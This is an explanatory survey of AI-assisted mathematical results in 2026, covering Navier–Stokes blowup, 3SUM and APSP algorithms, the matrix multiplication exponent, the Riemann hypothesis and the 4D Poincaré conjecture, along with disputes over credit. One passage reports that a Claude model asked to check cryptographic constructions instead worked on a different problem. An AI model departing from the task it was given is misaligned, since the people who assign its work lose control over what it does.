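OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that people then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. The model also translated each proof into Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean files leave no step unproved. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison's blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, points out that the company didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

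Specialists have described the strategies behind two of the results. The first is on sphere packing, where the previous general bound dated from 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026). OpenAI says its new bounds go down to the "Cohn–Elkies threshold". In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed how to get a bound from a single well-chosen function f. The function must equal 1 at the origin and never be positive at distance r or more from it. Its Fourier transform, which describes f as a combination of waves, must also equal 1 at the origin and never be negative.

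Suppose that balls of diameter r have their centres on a lattice with volume V per ball. The sum of f over the centres equals 1/V times a sum of values of the transform, by a standard formula. The first sum is at most 1, since only the centre at the origin can contribute a positive amount. The second sum is at least 1, so V is at least 1, and the share of space that the balls fill is at most the volume of one ball. A similar argument works for arrangements that aren't lattices. A better f allows a smaller r and so a stronger bound.

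According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own but that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. Miller says that OpenAI effectively plagiarized his research.

In the second result, Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. For a long time nobody knew whether such a group existed. Roughly, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a wheel. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are sofic. To see this, one can place N points on a circle and let the number k stand for a rotation by k steps. If N is large enough, rotations by small numbers combine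 exactly as the numbers do, and different small numbers always move a point to different places.

Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned by the result, but found it less novel once he treated it as he would a paper by a human. The key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript. But he criticized the announcement for saying that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI later changed that wording and said it would make small updates to the paper.

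Lean can't detect a missing citation. If Miller and Fournier-Facio are right, the proofs can still be correct, but they would be less original than the announcement suggested.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The company does not intend to claim the prize.

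The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right-hand side gives the effects of pressure, viscosity (which smooths out differences in speed) and the outside force. The fluid is also incompressible. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called blowup.

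The official problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough. A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts. C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C, and D follows. In the paper's example, the fluid starts at rest, its energy stays bounded, and a smooth force acts on it within a limited region, but the fluid's top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

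Any flow satisfies the equation if one defines the force f as whatever the other terms leave over. But this force usually becomes infinite when the speed does. The problem is to find a flow in which the infinite parts cancel and leave a smooth force.

The model built its flow around a vortex that shrinks towards a point. Fluid spirals inwards, spinning faster as it nears the axis, and flows out along the axis. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height like τ^(1/2 − h) and its energy like τ^(1/2 − 3h), while its speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − h). Here h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. With h = 0.005, a ten-thousandfold fall in τ makes the speeds about 105 times higher, but the energy about 87 times lower because the vortex has become so small.

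Far from the axis, the fluid circles more slowly with distance, and this part of the flow needs no outside force. The core and this outer region don't match in the ring between them, and an outside force that held them together would have to grow without limit.

The proof instead adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow in this ring. Suppose a pulse adds cos φ to the outward velocity and cos φ to the rotational velocity, where φ runs through whole cycles around the ring. Each addition averages to zero, but their product, cos² φ, averages to 1/2. So on average the pulse carries angular momentum outwards without moving any fluid outwards. Well-chosen pulses can supply the momentum transport that the ring lacks.

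A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from neighbouring layers of fluid that move at different speeds. The same difference in speed gradually shortens the pulse's wavelength until viscosity damps it faster than it grows, and the pulse fades away by itself.

Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain why the vortex needs a special shape. A pulse's momentum transport is proportional to the square of its strength, so even a negative strength can't reverse the direction of transport. Two families of pulses can therefore supply transport only in directions between their own, and the vortex must be shaped so that the missing transport always points in one of those directions. Repeated corrections reduce the remaining errors and leave a force that is smooth even at the moment of blowup.

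### The human share and the first explanations

In July, OpenAI published a prompt that had led to a proof of another conjecture about 50 years old. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt instructed the model to divide its work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents, which produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

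People at OpenAI steered the search throughout. They started it on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. They also set some easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. About 100 agents solved this in roughly 50 hours, without an outside force acting on the fluid. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful findings from one group to another. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

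On 3 September, before the announcement, Tao had used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could harm a field. According to the summary of his posts in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), a company might solve the problem with an enormous private search while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since done much of the work of making the proof understandable. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, they call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution.

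On 27 November they released *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which replaces large parts of the construction but keeps two of OpenAI's ideas. One is to hold five integrals of the flow fixed, so that a change to one part of the vortex doesn't disturb the rest. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses can supply the missing transport. They also mention that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have announced a blowup with no outside force.

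### What the proof owed to earlier work

Most specialists had attempted the problem without an outside force. Diego Córdoba, who works at a mathematical institute in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead made the force the basis of their method. They build a flow from infinitely many layers that are each harmless alone but together produce a blowup. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was rough, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one.

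Scientific American reports that Buckmaster took up their approach about a year before the announcement and worked on it with Alpöge. The two used several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced it late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI acknowledges their priority for that result.

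By then, the Navier–Stokes result was close to what experts expected. In a post on the Euler result, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao wrote that people widely believed a blowup with a smooth force should be possible. Specialists were unsure how to construct one.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The 16 references in the first version of OpenAI's paper included none of their work, although OpenAI cited them in its companion paper on the Euler equations. Two days later the European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that the solution followed a strategy "closely related" to that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and pointed to three references in OpenAI's paper, which the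 company had evidently added by then.

How much OpenAI's proof owes to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa depends on what one means by its strategy. Both approaches try to make an outside force smooth while the flow blows up, but Lei and Ren describe two different mechanisms. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, each layer of the flow amplifies a finer one. In OpenAI's proof, the blowup comes from the vortex, and the pulses repair its momentum balance. Other precedents for the pulses include earlier work on how small waves grow in a moving fluid, and convex integration, a technique that had already used oscillations to supply a chosen momentum transport. Those oscillations can be chosen more freely than the pulses, which have to follow the motion of the vortex.

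OpenAI's use of the rumours and its access to user data caused a separate dispute. Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing of his progress with Alpöge. He also asked whether it had used material that the two had entered into its products, but did not claim to know. Bubeck denied that it had, saying "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

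OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The difference between the two mechanisms is evidence against direct copying, but it doesn't rule out that kind of influence. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points to a wider problem of trust, since mathematicians may hesitate to enter unpublished ideas into the tools of a company that also competes with them.

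### Counterexamples and known techniques

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue that AI's advances in mathematics generally fall into two categories. They describe some as counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and the others as applications of known techniques that experts on the problem either didn't know or hadn't thought to use.

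| Result | Counterexample? | Known techniques in a new place? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Yes | The later explanation uses classical algebra; the model's own route is unclear |
| Sphere packing | No | Yes, including an argument from 2016 |
| Non-sofic group | Yes | Yes, ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019 |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Partly |

The categories overlap, since the unit distance result, which Schneier and his co-author use as their example of the second category, is also a counterexample. The Navier–Stokes proof, which appeared after their essay, fits the categories less well. It constructs a counterexample, but many specialists no longer expected the flow always to stay smooth. Its tools had precedents in the study of fluids, but the model had to do more than apply an existing technique to a new problem, because it had to design the vortex and the pulses to suit each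 other.

One reply is that much human mathematics fits these categories too. Lander and Parkin's sum of fifth powers was a counterexample. Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues also used one to disprove the sum-product conjecture, taking the idea of using number fields of large degree from OpenAI's proof. The two categories leave out very little, because a result that isn't a counterexample falls outside them only if its proof needs a new technique, and most published proofs don't. Schneier and his co-author themselves describe choosing the right direction or recognizing an unexpected connection as a form of creativity.

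The reply does not address their further point, that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Mathematicians did this, for example, when they invented ideals to deal with numbers that don't factor uniquely, and the unit distance proof depends on that theory. None of the results from July to September introduced anything comparable. The Navier–Stokes proof comes closest. Lei and Ren thought its ideas about vortices and pulses were worth keeping, though they used them to prove the same theorem again.

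## October to December 2026: results on famous problems

Lei and Ren took about eleven weeks to simplify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Between early October and early December, AI settled four more famous problems, and people understand some of the solutions far better than others. Two specialists explained the first result in a paper they tried to make accessible to non-experts, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of code.

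### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. For example, the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 8 does, because −7, 2 and 5 add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for a pair that brings the sum to zero by moving inwards from both ends, which takes about n² steps in total.

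All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map of n places. The textbook method takes each place in turn and checks whether going through it shortens the route between each pair of other places. This takes about n³ steps.

After decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists came to rely on the hypotheses that no method for 3SUM has an exponent below 2 and that no method for APSP has one below 3. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier. Its author believed both hypotheses but could offer little evidence except that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods.

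Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the steps compared with n², and it would halve them only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures leave out constant factors, which are enormous for these methods.

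The result matters because other work depended on the hypotheses. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns each case of A into cases of B, so a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. Researchers had used reductions from 3SUM and APSP to argue that many other problems were hard, but if one of those problems turns out to be easier than expected, the same reduction gives a faster method for 3SUM or APSP.

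One of these other problems is to find which of certain pairs of sets have a member in common, given two lists of N sets whose members all come from a small range of D possible elements. With four possible elements, one can write {1, 3, 4} as 1011 and {2, 3, 4} as 0111. Multiplying the two rows position by position and adding gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the number of shared members. The answers for all pairs of sets are the N² entries of the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix. The problem requires only about N²/√D of these entries.

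Computing those entries one by one takes D multiplications per entry, or N²√D in total. Fast matrix multiplication finds the whole product in about N² steps, but most of the entries it produces are not needed. Many specialists thought no method could be faster. If D is at most N^(1/18), the new method takes only about N²/D^0.063 steps.

The method uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, work with a small version of it. To find p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Then add up the six products

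(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) and (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ, for j = 1, 2 and 3,

and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). The result is always p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Take 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, for instance, with both x's equal to 1 and the y's equal to 1, 2 and 3. The six products are 18, 36, −9, −1, −4 and 3, which add up to 43. Subtracting 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 31.

This method uses seven multiplications for a sum that needs only two, but six of the products can each help with many entries at once. This is possible because the x's and y's can be anything, so one can build them from the calculations for other entries. In Karingula and Lovett's version, each shared product is used for k entries, where k is at least 81, and only the subtracted product is used for a single entry.

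The same identity works when the p's and q's are blocks of a matrix, and each use of it then halves D. Repeating it produces a tree of smaller and smaller products, and the method follows only the branches that contribute to an entry it needs. A branch of mostly private steps contributes to few entries, so the method can usually skip it. Branches with many shared steps contribute to so many entries that there are few such branches in total, and the method can compute them all without taking too long. Alman and Vassilevska Williams use a larger version of the identity, with ten products, and prove that the total falls below N². Preparing the factors afresh for every product would take too long, but each factor depends on only one of the two matrices, so the method can prepare it once and reuse it.

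### What the model supplied and what the authors changed

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, not to work on 3SUM. The security of these constructions depends on how hard it is to find a group of points in a network, all linked to one another, whose links have a total weight of zero. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens without human input.

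In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a confidentiality agreement. According to their paper, its central algorithm is essentially the model's, with a different presentation and different numerical settings. They replaced the reduction the model had devised to connect the algorithm with the network problem, using reductions already in the literature instead. They also removed the model's reliance on random choices, supplied missing citations, and rewrote the argument for readers who don't know the specialized algebra.

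Their main mathematical addition is a version that prepares the two matrices in advance and then answers questions about single entries as they arrive. It refutes three further conjectures for some matrix sizes. The authors left out some slightly faster methods, which they had generated with Claude, because these were much more complicated. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model proved its main results in Lean.

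The authors had already tried to prune matrix multiplication methods in this way, using identities including a later and better-known one by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, but had not succeeded. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced that the three further conjectures were false and had suggested this approach to students for years. One of them, Shyan Akmal, wrote up several failed attempts in 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams concluded that two simple prompts to publicly available Claude models would have been enough, given Akmal's notes and a 1982 paper by Coppersmith that uses Schönhage's identity. This suggests that the remaining gap was small, but the right paper was easier to choose once the answer was known.

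The strategy therefore applies a known technique to an open problem, which is the second step on the scale from rediscovery to the invention of a concept. The same experts worked on both matrix multiplication and 3SUM, so the technique came from a closely related area. The model's contribution was to find that an older identity had the structure the plan needed and to carry out the difficult count of the branches.

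The result speeds up many other problems, including one about comparing the structures of RNA molecules. For some others, it is now an open question whether a faster method exists. For example, deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line is at least as hard as 3SUM, and people took this as evidence that it requires about n² steps. The result removes that evidence, but a faster method for 3SUM does not provide one for the points problem. The result does not affect the version of 3SUM with four or more numbers.

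Karingula and Lovett released their simplified proof on 14 October. It gives weaker exponents, which they didn't try to optimize. They had a large group of AI agents explore possible simplifications, then refined the argument with ChatGPT and Codex.

### Matrix multiplication

Schönhage found his identity while looking for faster ways to multiply matrices, and in October OpenAI published a much faster method. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, takes about n^2.81 steps, because 2^2.81 is about 7.

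Later methods lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.3712. OpenAI lowered it to 2.258 and then to 9/4, or 2.25. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) reports that on 24 November the company released a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, which makes 9/4 the exact value.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Steps for n = 1,000 |
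|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | About 264,000,000 |
| 2.3712 | Best method before October 2026 | About 13,000,000 |
| 2.25 | OpenAI | About 5,600,000 |
| 2 | Number of entries in the answer | 1,000,000 |

For n = 1,000, n^2.25 is about 178 times smaller than n³. The numbers in the table leave out constant factors, so they show how the methods compare as n grows, not how long a computer would take. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches OpenAI's October results for new mathematical tools, notes that the proof offers "no competitive finite matrix size", so it has no immediate practical use.

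A method like Strassen's with exponent 9/4 would multiply matrices of 16 × 16 blocks with 16^(9/4) = 512 multiplications, compared with 4,096 for the school method. OpenAI's proof implies that schemes with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist for some number of blocks, but it doesn't construct one.

The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which can also be done with fewer multiplications than the usual method. The usual way to multiply a₀ + a₁t by b₀ + b₁t takes four, one for each product of an a and a b. Three are enough to find the three coefficients of the answer: a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁). Subtracting the first two from the third gives the middle coefficient, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀.

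Turning such savings into a bound for matrices requires many independent multiplication tasks at once, but the identities that save multiplications tend to produce tasks that share variables. Earlier record-holders used the laser method, which sets some of the variables to zero until the remaining tasks are independent. This loses part of the gain, because where several tasks share a variable, at most one of them is kept.

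OpenAI's proof keeps them all. It takes several copies of the overlapping tasks and multiplies the variables by various powers of a small number ε. Each remaining term has two labels, g and h, for the tasks its parts belong to, and the powers in that term add up to (g − h)². If the parts belong to the same task, this is 0 and the term keeps its full size. Otherwise the term has a factor of ε, ε⁴ or a higher power, so it vanishes as ε shrinks to zero. Separating the tasks in this way multiplies the computation required by only 5, which doesn't affect the exponent when one repeats the process on ever larger problems. Results from around 1980 show that one can turn an approximate identity like this into an exact one with little extra work.

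The last part uses Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, developed in the 1980s. The spectrum is the set of all measures of a multiplication task's size that satisfy certain rules. For example, the size of two independent tasks performed together must equal the sum of their sizes. Strassen proved that these measures together determine how much computation a task requires as it grows. OpenAI's proof bounds every measure, so it can establish the exponent without giving an explicit method.

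Mathematicians soon modified and extended OpenAI's proof. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) avoids the spectrum. It extends a "three-for-one" step in the proof and uses it to construct explicit schemes like Strassen's, with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends OpenAI's bound from the complex numbers to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), and also treats matrices that aren't square. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues replace the spectrum with a variant of a measure that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced.

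The theory and the use of polynomials are old, but separating overlapping tasks seems to be new. *What the Machine Invented* rates the argument as new for a bound of this kind, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* also credits it with new ideas. The faster method is therefore more than an application of a standard technique. It isn't clearly a transfer from another subfield, because Schönhage and Strassen worked on multiplying both polynomials and matrices. The separation step could become a standard tool if it proves useful on other problems.

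Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas one example is enough to show that a faster method exists. The obvious lower bound for the exponent is 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. Earlier work had shown that particular approaches can't get below certain exponents, but these results, called barriers, don't apply to other approaches.

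According to Maier, the exponent in OpenAI's November paper is formalized in Lean. The expositions described above were written before that paper and explain only the upper bound of 9/4, so they can't be used to place the lower bound on the scale of novelty.

The new exponent of matrix multiplication, ω = 9/4, also affects other results. Researchers often worked out what would follow if ω were 2. For instance, a standard method takes about m^(2ω/(ω + 1)) steps to find which links in a network of m links belong to a triangle. With ω = 2 this would be about m^1.333, and with ω = 9/4 it is about m^1.385.

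### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and near a large number t roughly one number in log t is prime. Adding up these shares gives an estimate for the number of primes up to x:

∫ dt/log t, with t running from 2 to x.

For a million, the estimate is about 78,627, which is 129 too high. For a billion, it is about 1,700 too high, out of nearly 51 million primes.

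The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is equivalent to the statement that the error never exceeds some constant times √x log x. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the error of 1,700 is well within the limit. Similarly, the number of heads in x coin tosses typically differs from x/2 by an amount on the order of √x. Before November 2026, nobody had even proved that the error stays below x^0.999 for all large x.

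The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated using the zeta function ζ(s) from the proof of problem 1196, extended to complex values of s. The hypothesis is that every zero of ζ(s), apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The identity Σ Λ(q)/qˢ = −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) links the zeros to a sum over powers of primes, because the right-hand side becomes infinite where ζ(s) = 0. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. These zeros lie symmetrically on both sides of the line with real part 1/2, so any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right, which causes a larger error.

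On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who had earlier announced the Jacobian counterexample, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes fall into classes. For example, every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and up to 100 these classes contain 5, 7, 6 and 5 primes. The generalized hypothesis limits how uneven such counts can become.

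According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note that doesn't contain the proof, and an archive of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Alpöge had also tried to produce a version in ordinary language. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

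The checks were unusually thorough. Sutherland compiled all the files and ran a separately written checking program on the proof, and Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks without finding an error. On 21 November two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. Several other checking programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false one.

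On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to check that the theorem in Lean was really the Riemann hypothesis. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes an independent audit that checked this. The archive uses Mathlib's own definitions of the zeta function and the hypothesis. The auditors also wrote out the statement in full, and Lean accepted it as a consequence of the archive's theorem. The proof relies only on Mathlib's three standard axioms.

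The audit's title refers to a condition in the archive that is always true. The condition may be pointless, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention it and Lean still has to derive the theorem from the axioms.

The strategy is mostly unknown. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the search. He guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This suggests a collaboration, unlike the first proof of problem 1196.

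Earlier attempts also began with simpler settings. In the 1940s André Weil proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and many people then tried to adapt his proof to the ordinary zeta function. Others looked for a physical or geometric system whose natural frequencies would match the function's zeros. The summary of Alpöge's account is too general to show whether the new proof completes one of these approaches or takes a different one.

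Nobody can therefore say yet how novel the proof is. The problem's fame doesn't show that the proof is novel, since the unit distance problem was also famous and its solution combined existing tools. The proof's length doesn't show it either, since much of the archive may be routine, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that the proof began to shrink after its release. If people can reduce it to a few hundred pages, they will be able to see which two ideas Alpöge meant and whether anyone had tried them together before.

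### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The four-dimensional sphere consists of the points at distance 1 from the origin in five-dimensional space, so its equation is x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅² = 1. Another space can be the same as this sphere in two senses. It is homeomorphic to the sphere if one can match their points one to one, continuously in both directions. It is diffeomorphic to the sphere if the matching can also be smooth in both directions, meaning that one can differentiate it any number of times.

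An exotic sphere is a smooth space that is homeomorphic to the ordinary sphere, which means the points of the two can be matched one to one so that the matching is continuous in both directions. But no such matching is smooth in both directions. On a line, matching each number x with x³ is continuous in both directions, but the reverse matching is the cube root, which isn't smooth at 0 because its graph is vertical there. The line isn't exotic, because matching each x with itself is smooth in both directions. John Milnor discovered the first exotic spheres in 1956, in seven dimensions.

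The Poincaré conjecture is that any space with the basic shape of a sphere, allowing for squashing and stretching, is homeomorphic to one. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and higher in 1961, Michael Freedman dimension four in 1982 and Grigori Perelman dimension three in 2002–2003. Freedman's theorem left open whether a four-dimensional sphere could be exotic, meaning homeomorphic to the standard sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it, and the smooth conjecture was that it couldn't.

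According to 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), the methods for higher dimensions don't carry over easily to four dimensions, and neither do the methods for three. Higher dimensions have enough room to move surfaces apart when they cross, but in four dimensions some crossings are hard to remove.

On 4 December OpenAI released six papers by an internal model that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), Faisal reports that the main paper is 177 pages long. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) adds that the papers give infinitely many exotic spheres.

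The papers contain two proofs. The first uses an invariant, a mathematical object that can be calculated for a space and is the same for any two diffeomorphic spaces. If a space and the ordinary sphere have different invariants, they can't be diffeomorphic. The difficulty in four dimensions was to find an invariant that would reveal such a difference, and a space that differs from the sphere in this way.

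The invariant in this proof comes from knot theory. A link is one or more closed loops, possibly knotted or tangled together. Khovanov homology assigns to every link a collection of vector spaces, whose elements can be added together and multiplied by numbers. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains how Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had used it to define "lasagna modules". To build one, mathematicians take a surface inside a four-dimensional space and cut several small balls out of the space. The surface meets the edge of each ball in a link, and they label the ball with an element of that link's Khovanov homology. These labelled surfaces, with rules for when two of them count as equal, form the module.

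For the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, the module has only one dimension, so any two of its elements are proportional. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, describes how the main paper uses this kind of invariant. The main paper constructs spaces with the basic shape of a sphere, which are homeomorphic to the ordinary sphere by Freedman's theorem. These spaces contain surfaces made of pairs of parallel tori, which are doughnut-shaped surfaces, with the two tori in each pair facing opposite ways. The paper proves that these surfaces give linearly independent elements of the module, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Two elements of a one-dimensional module can't be linearly independent, so the spaces are exotic.

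Topologists build four-dimensional spaces by gluing together standard pieces called handles, which come in types numbered from 0 to 4. The ordinary sphere needs only one handle of type 0 and one of type 4, but the proof shows that every way of building the new spaces also needs handles of types 1 and 3. It also shows that removing a small ball from one of the new spaces leaves a space that can't fit smoothly inside the ordinary sphere, whereas the ordinary sphere with a ball removed can.

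The second proof uses torus fillings and monopoles. In a torus filling, mathematicians glue a thickened torus into a four-dimensional space with a matching hole, and different ways of gluing can produce different spaces. Monopoles are solutions to certain equations from physics. A suitable count of them depends on the smooth structure of a space, so mathematicians can use it to distinguish an exotic sphere from the ordinary one. Simon Donaldson introduced equations from physics into four-dimensional topology in the 1980s, so the general approach is well established.

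OpenAI also released a Lean proof, following the monopole route, that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. It doesn't cover the other conclusions, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. The proof with lasagna modules had no Lean version on 5 December. Morrison then started a public project to formalize it and invited others to have their AIs work on it.

Morrison writes that the lasagna proof follows a programme that the modules' three inventors helped develop. So the choice of invariant was not the model's idea, which suggests that the method of detection belongs on the second step of the scale. But such a programme specifies what to calculate and leaves open which spaces to try. Topologists had proposed candidates for exotic spheres for decades, but none had worked. If the model's spaces came from a new way of gluing, the construction would rank higher than the method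 of detection. The papers total about 465 pages and were one day old on 5 December, so specialists had not had time to compare the construction with the earlier candidates.

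## Credit for AI results and the hope of a shared Fields Medal by 2030

In May 2026, Luong hoped that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. *Nature*'s main example at the time was the proof of problem 1196. By December, AI had helped to settle two of the seven Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, so the quality of the mathematics is now a much smaller obstacle to a shared medal. But the medal is awarded to people, and mathematicians disagree about who deserves the credit when a model finds a proof.

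### The rules of the Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards the Fields Medal every four years at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the IMU's page *Fields Medal*, the medal recognizes outstanding achievement "for existing work and for the promise of future achievement". The 2026 congress took place in Philadelphia in July. The next medals are due in 2030, so Luong's date leaves only one opportunity.

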